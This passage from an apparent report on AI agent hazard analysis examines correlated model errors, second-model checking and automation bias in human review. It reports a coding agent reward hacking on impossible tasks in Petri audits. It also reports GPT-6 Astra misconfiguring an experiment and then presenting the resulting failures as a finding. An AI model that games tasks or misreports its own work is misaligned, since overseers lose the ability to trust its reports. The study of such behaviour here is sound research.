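A team that suspects gaps in a model's hazard list can run the model again or ask a second model to check. Both take little effort, but their value depends on how often the two analyses miss the same hazards. Suppose an agent has 40 hazards and each analysis misses 30 percent of them. If the misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the hazards, or about four, are on neither list. If both analyses miss the same hazards, the figure is 30 percent, or twelve.

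Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. They apply it to two models that accept the same false claim, but it works equally well for two analyses that miss the same hazard:

missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of hazards that each analysis misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when they are independent. When each misses 30 percent, the share that both miss is 0.09 + 0.21ρ. A team that gives the second analysis a different job from the first hopes for a negative correlation, which would bring that share below 9 percent.

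### How often models fail together

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether fixed claims were true. They read each judgment both from the model's text and from its internal activity, using a simple classifier called a probe. With one kind of probe, errors correlated at 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But both models in a pair accepted the same false claims almost as often in mixed pairs (8.9 percent of false claims) as in same-family pairs (9.8 percent), and with another kind of probe the mixed pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. The rate of shared mistakes in individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent.

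How many hazards the second model misses can matter more than whether it comes from the same family as the first. Suppose the first model misses 30 percent of hazards. If a second model from the same family also misses 30 percent, and the two models' misses have a correlation of 0.36, both will miss 16.6 percent. If a model from a different family misses 40 percent, with a correlation of 0.26, both will miss 17.8 percent, even though their errors are more independent.

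Correlations can also be much higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found a mean error correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The table shows what the formula gives with these figures for two analyses that each miss 30 percent of 40 hazards. None of the experiments concerned hazard lists, so the table's results are only illustrations.

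| Correlation | Where it comes from | Missed by both | Hazards missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent misses | 9.0% | 3.6 |
| 0.26 | Different families judging claims | 14.5% | 5.8 |
| 0.36 | Same family judging claims | 16.6% | 6.6 |
| 0.77 | Three companies' models forecasting | 25.2% | 10.1 |
| 1 | Identical misses | 30.0% | 12.0 |

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation φ between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes for k models:

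effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more such models can't raise the result above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If the models' errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such case. Some of the 51 may be debatable, with the models sharing a defensible reading of the sentences.

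*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that the average correlation between models' errors doesn't determine how often they all fail at once. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, every model failed on 5.2 percent, more than twice the share predicted from their correlations, though the estimate rests on only 17 problems. A request to list hazards is a free-response question, and shared failures became more common when Chen asked science questions in that form instead of as multiple choice, with every model failing on 12.7 percent.

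#### Pool the lists instead of voting

Most of these studies test whether a group of models can agree on the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a multiple-choice test. When several of them got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. But for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer.

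An audit team should pool its models' lists, because a threat scope, unlike an exam question, can include more than one answer. A vote would remove any hazard that only one model listed, and finding those hazards is the main reason to consult several models. The 98.4 percent figure is probably too optimistic a guide, since some of the 15 models could have picked the right option by luck, which is not possible when a model has to list an unfamiliar hazard itself.

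Pooling helps only if the models have different ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and found that different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes with the same phrases. Its measure may exaggerate the similarity, because *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that on about half the prompts, even answers with different ideas exceed the original study's similarity threshold of 0.7. A count of ideas showed that the overlap varied by topic, with 71.5 percent of answers giving the most common idea for "change" and 23 percent for "nature". Hazards may vary in the same way, with nearly every model listing prompt injection and far fewer listing an attendee who never hears about a new time.

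### Asking the same model under a different framing

A model can omit a hazard it can identify because the prompt directed it to something else. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested this with 64 short descriptions of radiology findings. Each contained a lung nodule and an emergency, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung. Four models received every description with three different instructions, and two judge models checked whether each answer mentioned the emergency.

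| Model | "Detailed work-up of the nodule" | "Only the nodule" | "All clinically significant findings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% |

The zeros are unsurprising, because that instruction told the models not to mention anything else. The column for the detailed work-up is more worrying, because GPT-4o left out 92 percent of the emergencies even though nothing in that request forbade a warning.

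More capable models differed widely on a subset of 24 descriptions. GPT-5 never mentioned the emergency under either narrow instruction, although only nine of its work-ups were usable. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 percent, even when told to report only the nodule. In driving scenarios, where the hazards were easier to notice, the four original models omitted fewer of them.

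The models missed the emergency partly because their answers were short. When Shin asked a single question about the nodule, answers averaged 189 characters and almost none mentioned the emergency. With three questions, answers averaged 1,046 characters and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 88 percent of cases, but the two OpenAI models still never did.

A prompt for STRIDE threats is narrow in the same sense. The team could ask the same model, in a fresh session, what could go wrong for anyone the calendar agent deals with, with or without an attacker. The answer could include hazards that fit no STRIDE heading, such as late notices.

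Shin also tried a second model as critic. GPT-4o-mini wrote 24 narrow reports, each of which omitted the emergency in the original description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with its description and was told to flag any critical finding the report had omitted. It flagged all 24 emergencies. On 24 matched descriptions without an emergency, it raised three false alerts, none of which invented an emergency. The second model may not have been necessary, because GPT-4o-mini reported almost every emergency itself when asked for all significant findings. Most of the improvement probably came from asking the broader question.

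Listing hazards is harder than reporting the emergency, which was written in the description, so the model only had to repeat it. The calendar agent's tool descriptions don't mention a leak to Bob's colleagues, so a model has to infer it from two tools. Shin's measure also counts only emergencies that the same model reported under the broad instruction, so it excludes anything a model overlooks under every prompt. Asking again can recover what the first prompt suppressed, but these results give no reason to expect it to recover anything else the model missed.

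A specific prompt can find more than a broad one. In the SafeAudit experiments described earlier, a plain request for ways an agent could fail exposed fewer failures not already covered than a prompt about chains of tool calls did. After a STRIDE pass, a team would therefore do better to use two further prompts, one about harm without an attacker and one about chains of calls, than to ask generally for anything missing.

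### A second model as checker

A checking model usually reads the first model's work as well as the system description. If that work contains errors, the checker may adopt them. Liu and Gao (2026) studied this with program code in *Trusting the Tool*. They paired 916 C and C++ functions that had security flaws with their repaired versions, and ran 16,572 audits using eleven model configurations from four vendors.

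In most of the audits, the model received notes from a program-analysis tool along with the code. Liu and Gao falsified some of the notes in one of two directions:

- A false assurance told the model that a flawed function contained the safety check it actually lacked. One such note cited line 12 as the check, when line 12 only returned an error value.
- A false alarm told the model that a repaired function lacked a check it actually had.

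Each false note was compared with a true note about the same operation. False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, with the largest drop in both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. For deepseek-chat, detection fell from 75 to 64 percent. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. With deepseek-chat they raised it from 67 to 79 percent, because the model looked at the operation and found the check that was missing according to the note.

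The models mostly missed problems because they did not look for them. In its audits, deepseek-chat disputed 80 percent of the false alarms but only 28 percent of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate call to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances, almost as many as the 79 percent of false alarms. Unlike an alarm, which gives the model something to search for, an assurance suggests that the search is over. Qwen-Plus, however, disputed assurances at least as often as alarms.

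#### Alarms and assurances in a hazard list

A hazard entry is a warning that something can go wrong. If checkers treat hazard lists as they treat these notes, a second model will remove some bad entries, which improves precision but leaves recall unchanged.

A threat scope also contains assurances, such as "not applicable" in an STPA slot, a remark that the login system already prevents an attack, or a statement that the list covers every tool. Each can hide a missing hazard, and a checker is more likely to accept it. For example, the first model might write that `list_events` needs no entries because it only reads data. A checker that accepts this will not check what the agent does with the data afterwards.

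Better instructions did not reliably solve the problem. Presenting assurances as claims that still needed checking raised deepseek-chat's detection by 18 points on the first set of functions, but by only about 8 points on a new set, a gain small enough to be chance. It worked better to have a separate call compare each assurance with the code, then show the auditing model which ones the code contradicted. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent without lowering accuracy when the assurances were true. For Qwen-Plus, the gain was 6 points and not statistically significant. Showing the model the contradicted assurances helped more than removing them without telling it.

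An audit team can copy this procedure by extracting every "not applicable" and every claimed safeguard from the list and having a model check each one separately against the agent's code and tool descriptions. For `list_events`, the check would show that the tool returns all event details and that another tool can send them to other people.

The procedure needs a claim to check, and a model that omits a hazard usually makes no claim about it. Tools like the one by Tetteh and colleagues help by making the model give a reason for every slot it leaves without a hazard, but the model gives no reason for an action that has no slot. The checker also needs evidence that can refute the claim. Liu and Gao wrote every false assurance so that a reader of the function could disprove it. But a claim such as "Each address belongs to one attendee" may be impossible to disprove from an agent's code, because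 only the company's mail settings show that one address is a list for the whole department.

Two models can also be tested for shared mistakes without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues present each model with a claim and its opposite, such as "this agent can email people who are not attendees" and "this agent can email only attendees". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. Depending on the dataset and models, such contradictions accounted for 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' text answers, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer yes. In the remaining shared errors, the models answered consistently, so the test could not distinguish these errors from agreement on the truth. This test, too, covers only claims that somebody has thought to write down.

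#### What a completed checklist can do to the checker

Before the main study, Liu and Gao ran a pilot with deepseek-chat on 30 pairs. The model judged both functions correctly in 10 pairs when it worked from the code alone, and in 11 when it also had the tool's notes as facts. When it received the same notes as a checklist of obligations, it got only 5 or 6 pairs right, and it tended to declare the function safe after finishing the checklist.

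Thirty pairs and one model are weak evidence, and judging a function is different from listing hazards. But the result is relevant when a team gives a model a completed hazard table and asks whether anything is missing, which is a common request. After going through twenty filled slots, the model may answer that nothing is missing.

The team can instead have the second model analyse the system before it sees the table. Liu and Gao tried a similar order, having the model audit the code first and reconsider after reading the notes. In their development tests, this was the only arrangement in which true notes measurably helped, but it did little to counter false assurances.

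### What else the auditor model reads

A second model's findings also depend on the documents it gets. *Audit tools of the trade* measured this in Petri, with 20 runs for most combinations of auditor, target and material. The effects were clearest for reward hacking, defined here as a coding agent using an unintended workaround on an impossible task. A panel of judge models scored the behaviour from 1 to 10.

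When Grok 4.5 was the auditor, giving it an unrelated codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 with one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 with the other. A team using that set-up might have concluded that its agent rarely cheats. Giving the auditor transcripts of the target on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

The transcripts came with the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. In a follow-up, the auditor received only the abstract, and most of the increase remained. The abstract's account of how models cheat on impossible tasks was apparently more useful than transcripts of the target cheating. The increase did not recur when the same behaviour was described differently, and neither the transcripts nor the abstract had a consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests.

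These experiments measured which failures an auditor provokes, and the effect on a written list could be different. They still suggest a reason not to show the second model the first model's list. If one abstract can redirect an audit, a confidently presented list of forty hazards probably can too. The team can instead give the second model different evidence, such as user complaints or the agent's transcripts.

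Safety filters also cause gaps. In the runs on harmful compliance, they refused GPT-5.6 Sol's requests as a possible cybersecurity risk unless the auditor had the codebase. A second supplier's model is clearly useful here, because a model can't list an attack it refuses to discuss.

#### Who merges the lists

A team that has two lists may ask one of the models to combine them. Models that act as judges tend to prefer text they wrote themselves, according to earlier research that Gorbett and colleagues cite. A model that merges its own list with an engineer's could therefore discard entries that only the engineer had found.

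Models can also misread the flaws in their own work. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks its staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six recent models met the group's standard for employees. In an earlier round (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An auditor model could explain away a gap in its own list in the same way. It is safer to keep every entry from both lists, with a note of its source, until a person rejects it.

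### When the auditor and the agent share a base model

Companies often build many products on one base model, so the calendar agent and the model that lists its hazards may be the same model with different instructions. The auditor may then miss the hazards that the agent handles badly, in addition to the risk that two auditors miss the same ones.

Suppose the agent has 40 hazards and would fail on 10 of them, while the auditor model leaves 12 off its list. If the omissions are unrelated to the failures, about 3 of the 10 failures will go untested (10 × 12/40). If the auditor model overlooks every hazard the agent would fail on, all 10 will go untested and the agent will pass its audit. Recall, the usual measure, is 70 percent in both cases, so it would not reveal the difference.

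There is indirect evidence that a related model may miss the same hazards as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were substantially more correlated when the models shared a developer or base architecture. Scoring could also be biased, since *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models favoured their own judgments, and those of other models in their family, even after the researchers accounted for quality. If the judge in an audit shares the agent's base model, it may not flag an email that discloses a medical appointment to explain a schedule change.

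But an agent's failure during a task doesn't prove that its base model would leave the hazard off a list. GPT-4o omitted most of Shin's emergencies while working on the nodule but reported nearly all of them when asked for every significant finding. Likewise, a scheduling agent trying to be helpful may reveal an appointment that the same model would have flagged if asked about privacy. Sharing a base model is most dangerous for hazards that the model doesn't recognise under any prompt.

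Direct evidence is scarce. In one of the four pairings in *Audit tools of the trade*, Grok 4.5 audited itself. Transcripts raised its reward-hacking scores, as they did in the other pairings, so it could at least provoke that failure in its own model. The study wasn't designed to isolate the effect of the auditor and target sharing a base model, and the targets differed in other ways.

On this evidence, a team should choose an auditor from another developer when one of similar ability is available, but shouldn't accept a much weaker model just for diversity. It should also check which base model each product uses, since two brands can run on the same one. If it has to use the agent's own base model, it should at least change the prompt and the evidence the auditor sees, and be more suspicious if the audit finds no hazards.

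### A test of what a second model adds

Researchers could measure the benefit with the kind of reference list proposed earlier, compiled from several expert teams and real incidents. One model would draft a hazard list for each agent. The hazards it missed would then be the test for everything that follows:

recovery = (hazards the first list missed and the second found) / (hazards the first list missed)

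If both analyses miss 30 percent, recovery is 70 percent when their misses are independent, about 45 percent at a correlation of 0.36, and zero when they miss the same hazards. The researchers would compare five kinds of second list, with equal computing budgets and a common limit on length:

1. The same model with the same prompt.
2. The same model with a different framing.
3. A model of similar ability from the same developer, with the original prompt.
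4. A model of similar ability from another developer, with the original prompt.
5. The model from the fourth condition, after it has read the first list.

Comparing the first two conditions measures the effect of the framing, and comparing the first with the fourth measures the effect of changing the supplier. The difference between the last two shows whether reading the draft helps the second model or narrows its search. The researchers should also count the invalid entries each second list adds, because somebody has to remove them.

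One agent would not be enough to estimate precisely what share of missed hazards a second list recovers. If the first list misses 12 of an agent's 40 hazards and the second finds six of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for that share runs from 21 to 79 percent. With ten such agents and 60 of 120 missed hazards recovered, the interval narrows to about 41 to 59 percent, or somewhat wider if results vary a lot between agents.

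To isolate the effect of a shared base model, the researchers would build every agent twice, on base models A and B, and have both models write a threat scope for each version. They would then test both versions on the whole reference list and count the failures each scope left out. If each model omits more of the failures of agents built on that same model, the shared base is the likely cause. If A is simply worse at writing scopes, it will omit more failures for both versions.

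## Whether human reviewers restore what the model left out

A person who checks a model's hazard list has to strike out wrong entries and add hazards that the model left out. Psychologists have studied both tasks since the 1990s, mostly with simulated flights. They call it a commission error when someone follows an aid's wrong advice, and an omission error when someone overlooks a problem because the aid didn't point it out. Omission errors matter more for a threat scope.

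### Eighty students with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated flight with an automated aid to people who flew without one. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. They had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. For half of the students, the aid announced these events and told them which button to press.

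There were 100 events in just over an hour. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction another six times. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | (no instructions) |
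| Correct responses, out of the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, out of all 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid missed 3 percent of the six events that the aid did not announce, and students with it missed 41 percent. These events were clearly visible on a gauge, which stayed in its red zone for ten seconds if nobody responded. The aid still improved the overall score because it was right about the other 88 events.

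Students with the aid underestimated its reliability, guessing on average that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, Skitka gave the aid to 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs, and tried several remedies. Some students were told they had to verify every instruction. Others saw the word "Verify" next to each one. A third group learned about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them. This training cut the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but nothing measurably reduced the number of missed events, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the study in an aviation psychology journal.

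Pairs missed as many events as students who worked alone. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so a second reviewer with no other task might help more. Even so, an audit team shouldn't expect a warning about automation bias to make reviewers better at finding missing hazards. The warning may only make them stricter about the hazards already listed.

### Why people overlook what an aid leaves out

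Siddique cites a 2010 synthesis by Parasuraman and Manzey that traces both kinds of error to how people direct their attention. Researchers have mostly rejected carelessness as the explanation. Siddique also cites the synthesis and a 2012 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt for the finding that people who work with automated systems tend to prioritize monitoring the output over doing their own analysis.

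In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) worked out several ways this can happen. They had studied breast cancer screening, where a program marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and a clinician decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. The program prevented some errors and caused others, depending on the clinician and the case. It could cause errors even among clinicians who said they distrusted it.

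Once the program has marked an image, a clinician may search less of it. The clinician may also treat the absence of a mark as evidence that an area is harmless, which the designers never intended, or may start to demand stronger evidence before acting on an unmarked area.

The same could happen to someone reviewing a hazard list for the calendar agent. The reviewer may not trace what the agent does with event titles, because the list already has several entries about privacy. They may assume somebody considered late notices and ruled them out. Or they may think of the screen outside the meeting room but decide it can't be important because it isn't on the list.

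Alberdi and colleagues also explain how a more sensitive aid can make people miss more. A program that catches more cancers usually marks more harmless areas too, and clinicians spend time working out why each mark is there. Under time pressure, they complete less of their own search. This can happen even when they don't trust the program too much. A long hazard list can take time away from a reviewer's own search in the same way. At three minutes each, reading and judging the 183 unsafe control actions in the longest lists from the tool by Tetteh and colleagues would take a reviewer more than nine hours.

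A hazard reviewer has a harder task than the students or the clinicians in one respect. Anyone who looks in the right place can see a red gauge or a shadow on an X-ray, but the reviewer has to imagine Bob's colleagues reading about a medical appointment, because nothing in the calendar agent's documents shows it happening.

### Studies of people who check language models

Much of the newer work on reviewing threats concerns wrong entries. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, planned an experiment on threat validation, the step in which analysts decide which threats on a list are real. Participants would judge threats to two common software tasks, updating a code repository on GitHub and deploying an application on Kubernetes. Each of four groups would have advice from ChatGPT, a data flow diagram, both or neither.

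Half of the threats on the list in Mbaka and Tuma's study are bogus. One describes an outsider without a login who submits code to the repository, which GitHub's branch protection rules are supposed to prevent. Mbaka and Tuma expected people who trusted the model's first answer to accept more bogus threats. They ran a pilot with 41 master's students and planned to recruit professionals next, but they don't appear to have published results from professionals.

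Even with those results, the experiment could not show whether reviewers restore missing hazards, because participants can accept a bogus threat or reject a real one but get no credit for thinking of a threat that isn't on the list. It could still show how often reviewers reject real threats, and every such rejection creates a new gap in the scope. A related experiment by Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues, in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, also starts from threats that somebody has already identified.

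In the closest recent study, by Park and colleagues, 71 students looked for failures in a shopping assistant. The students nearly always kept the category of failure that an AI aid assigned, and rarely edited the reports that another aid drafted. But while the first aid flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 attempts that students made with its help, the students counted only 51 of those attempts as successful. They seem to have accepted the aid's choice of category much more readily than its judgment that a failure had occurred.

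The students also decided which attacks had succeeded, and no independent expert checked their decisions. Their success rate may therefore have risen partly because their attacks improved and partly because the aid led them to call more responses failures.

Park and colleagues report agreement figures only for the attempts that the aid flagged. To learn about omissions, we would need to know how often students found a failure in the 35 attempts it did not flag.

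The study's figures on coverage are more useful. On average, the students tried more kinds of attack with the aids, though 33 of the 71 showed no increase. But even without the aids, the students as a group tried every kind of attack and looked for every kind of failure in the study's two lists. The aids mostly led more students to the same ideas, so about 21 students thought of the typical kind of attack rather than 10. An audit with one reviewer could gain a lot from this, but a team that pools the lists of many people would gain much less.

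### Siddique's formula for serial review

Siddique tries to calculate how much serial review loses. The measure of quality is the share of all safety-critical issues that the final analysis contains, which is the same as recall against a perfect reference list. For one reviewer, the formula is

expected quality = qAI + (1 − qAI) × a × g × qh

The model lists a share qAI of the hazards, and the reviewer finds some of the rest. Working alone, the reviewer would find a share qh. The factor a is the fraction of the reviewer's ability that remains after reading the model's draft, and g is the fraction of the usual time that the reviewer still has.

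Siddique sets qAI at 0.65 and qh at 0.85, and calculates a by multiplying three factors. The last column of the table shows how the result falls with each added factor.

| Factor | Value | Meaning | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | The reviewer searches as well as if there were no draft | 0.948 |
| Framing | 0.8 | The draft narrows the reviewer's idea of what counts as a hazard | 0.888 |
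| Attention | 0.3 | The reviewer spends 70 percent of the effort on checking entries | 0.721 |
| Confidence | 0.7 | The reviewer keeps only 70 percent of the hazards that the model did not list | 0.700 |
| Time (g) | 0.6 | Managers cut the analysis from 40 hours to 24 | 0.680 |

So a is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168, and the result is

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

If an agent has 40 hazards, a person working alone finds 34. In serial review, the model lists 26 and the reviewer adds about one of the 14 it missed.

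These values are assumed, not measured. Attention has the largest effect, and its value assumes that 30 percent of the effort finds 30 percent of the hazards. That is doubtful, because people usually find the obvious hazards first. If each hour of searching instead finds the same fraction of the remaining hazards, a person who finds 85 percent in the full time would find 43 percent in the first 30 percent of it. Treating both the lost attention and the shorter schedule this way raises expected quality from 0.68 to 0.71, which is still well below 0.85.

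Two other assumptions in the formula favour serial review. The first is that the reviewer never deletes a correct entry. The second is that the hazards the model missed are no harder for the reviewer to find than any others, although a model is likely to miss some hazards because they are obscure.

#### How good the model has to be

Siddique also calculates how good the model must be before serial review stops doing harm, and gives the answer as 0.74. This appears to be a mistake, because the paper's own formula gives a higher figure:

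qAI ≥ qh(1 − ag) / (1 − ag × qh) = 0.85 × 0.899 / 0.914 ≈ 0.84

With a model at 0.74, serial review reaches only 0.76. A team that relied on the published threshold would expect to break even but would lose about nine percentage points.

We can also ask how much of their ability reviewers must keep. With a model at 0.65, serial review matches the person alone if the product of a and g is at least

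(0.85 − 0.65) / (0.35 × 0.85) ≈ 0.67

Siddique's values put this product at 0.10. As a rough comparison, students in Skitka's first experiment noticed 59 percent of the unannounced events with the aid and 97 percent without it, based on the average number missed, so they kept about 61 percent of their ability. (Skitka's discussion gives the first figure as 65 percent, which doesn't match the average.) If hazard reviewers also kept 61 percent, serial review would reach 0.83 and do only slight harm. Watching gauges is too different from imagining hazards for this to settle the matter, but the case against serial review depends heavily on how much of their ability hazard reviewers keep, which nobody has measured.

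An audit team could measure how reading a hazard list affects what reviewers find. The team would take a list that several experts consider good and delete ten entries, preferably of the kinds that models tend to omit. Some reviewers would get the shortened list and a description of the system, and others would get only the description. If the first group found an average of three of the ten deleted hazards and the second found six, reading the list would have halved the number found. By the calculation above, that would be enough to make serial review worse than working alone.

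### Changing the order of work

Siddique applies similar formulas to the other three workflows.

| Workflow | Expected quality |
|---|---|
| The model drafts and a person reviews | 0.68 |
| People do the analysis and the model does the formatting | 0.84 |
| A person works alone | 0.85 |
| People and the model work separately, then merge their lists | 0.88 |
| A person writes a list, then the model looks for gaps | 0.90 |

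The figure for separate work assumes three human analysts, and comes from

1 − ρs − (1 − ρ)(1 − qh)ᵏ(1 − qAI)

where k is the number of analysts and ρs represents blind spots that the people and the model share. Siddique sets ρ at 0.3 and s at 0.4, so 12 percent of hazards stay hidden from everyone. Three analysts and a model then reach 0.879. But if we remove the model from the same formula, the three analysts reach 0.878 by themselves, so the gain over one person comes almost entirely from the extra people.

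With one analyst and the model, the formula gives 0.84, which is less than the 0.85 for the analyst alone. That is impossible if the merged list keeps every entry, because adding the model's hazards can't remove any of the analyst's. The chosen values are inconsistent, since they imply that the analyst and the model miss about 16 percent of hazards in common, when the analyst misses only 15 percent in total. Consistent values would give a result between 0.85, if the model finds nothing new, and 0.95, if the two miss hazards independently.

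For the last workflow, Siddique assumes that the model loses 30 percent of its ability because the person's list influences it, and that the person accepts 70 percent of its new suggestions:

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 0.90

#### The schedule matters as much as the order

The comparison between 0.68 and 0.90 is uneven, because only the first figure includes the cut from 40 hours to 24. Siddique says that such cuts would also affect the list a person writes before consulting the model, but leaves them out of the calculation. With 60 percent of the time, the person's share falls to 0.51, and the results are:

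| Order | Full time | 60 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Person first | 0.90 | 0.67 |

On these assumptions, the person-first order loses all of its advantage if managers shorten the schedule. If people find the obvious hazards first, as in the alternative calculation above, the order keeps some of its advantage (0.78 against 0.71). In both cases, a team that adopts this order but also takes the time saving it wanted from the model will get much less than the published 0.90.

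Siddique recommends treating the number of hours allotted to an analysis as a safety decision, with a minimum that managers can't negotiate away. Shortening the schedule causes gaps that don't show in the finished table, so managers may shorten the schedule again.

### Why the penetration testers did better with a model

Siddique's formula allows for the apparent exception described earlier, in which penetration testers with a model found far more weaknesses than those without one. When a model finds more than the person would, even a reviewer who adds nothing ends up with a better list than they would have made alone. In that experiment, the coding agent working alone made about four times as many findings as the average person without a model.

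The result also fits the formula less well because people working with the model did worse on average than the model alone. If they had kept everything it found, they should have done at least as well. The agent ran alone only once, so the difference could be luck. The testers may also have steered the model away from places where it would have kept finding weaknesses and towards the inner network, which the agent never reached by itself.

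Quick feedback probably explains some of the benefit. A tester who tries an attack soon learns whether it works, so a bad suggestion wastes little time, and a successful attack can open up a new part of the network to search. Someone who reviews a threat scope may wait months to learn whether an entry was right, and may never learn that one was missing.

But feedback comes only from attacks that somebody tries, and nearly all the assisted testers who got inside took the same route. The experiment also differed from serial review in that the model did much of the work, the testers directed it as they went instead of reading a finished list, and everyone had the same eight hours. Yu and colleagues didn't vary these conditions separately, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Researchers could isolate the effect of feedback by giving two groups the same model and withholding one group's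 attack results until the end.

Audit teams can run small tests while they are still writing the scope, without waiting for that experiment. For example, trying the calendar agent on a few private events and clashing meetings takes less than an hour and could reveal the leaked appointment to a reviewer who would never have thought of it from the tool descriptions.

### What might help reviewers

#### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

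The best-known remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Siddique cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that "cognitive forcing" measures of this kind significantly reduced over-reliance on AI. But people in that study were making decisions with an AI's advice, which is a different task from writing an open-ended list. Reviewers who write their own list first can still omit the same hazards as the model.

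The main benefit of having a reviewer write their own hazard list may be that a written entry is harder to abandon than a passing thought. The reviewer could still drop entries that are missing from the model's list when comparing the two. The team can guard against this by saving the reviewer's list before anyone opens the model's, and by requiring a written reason for every entry removed later.

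#### Dividing the work

Park and colleagues propose deciding for each task whether to automate it, augment it (the AI proposes and a person decides) or reserve it for people. For example, the students read the shopping assistant's replies and chose the next step without help, while the aids covered the other tasks.

The students took a much more active role with the suggested attacks than with the drafted reports. Of the 71 students, 21 ignored the suggestions and wrote all their own attacks, and 17 combined suggestions with their own, whereas hardly anyone changed a report. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the reports when the AI was involved. Park and colleagues conclude that people play a more active role when an aid gives them material to think about than when it gives them a judgement to approve.

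That reading is sensible, but the study didn't compare different ways of dividing the work, and people may find writing a report less interesting than thinking up an attack. If the reading is right, it would be a reason to ask the model for questions or short scenarios about each part of the system, rather than a finished table, when preparing a threat scope. One question might be who else can read what the agent writes in a booking, which the reviewer would then answer.

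Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI systems. The practitioners wanted to see what an audit had covered as well as what it had found, and to evaluate the auditing aids themselves. One worried that AI-generated prompts "converge upon averages". Siddique makes a related suggestion that independent assessors ask which workflow produced a hazard table and how many entries came from the model, because they can't tell from the finished table whether engineers thought it through or merely edited a model's draft. A team can answer both questions if it records the source of every entry from the start.

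#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee those systems "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and the provision may be the first in EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

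The duty concerns people who oversee a high-risk system in use, such as one that helps select job candidates. It would not normally apply to an auditor who reads a model's list of hazards for a calendar agent. It is still a useful example because an audit team might also warn its reviewers about automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for placing the explicit duty on the provider. The provider controls the system's design and instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, training and the working environment, which the organisation using the system controls. A provider might also treat the duty as met once it has put a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the measures have to work, and that the organisations using these systems should share the responsibility.

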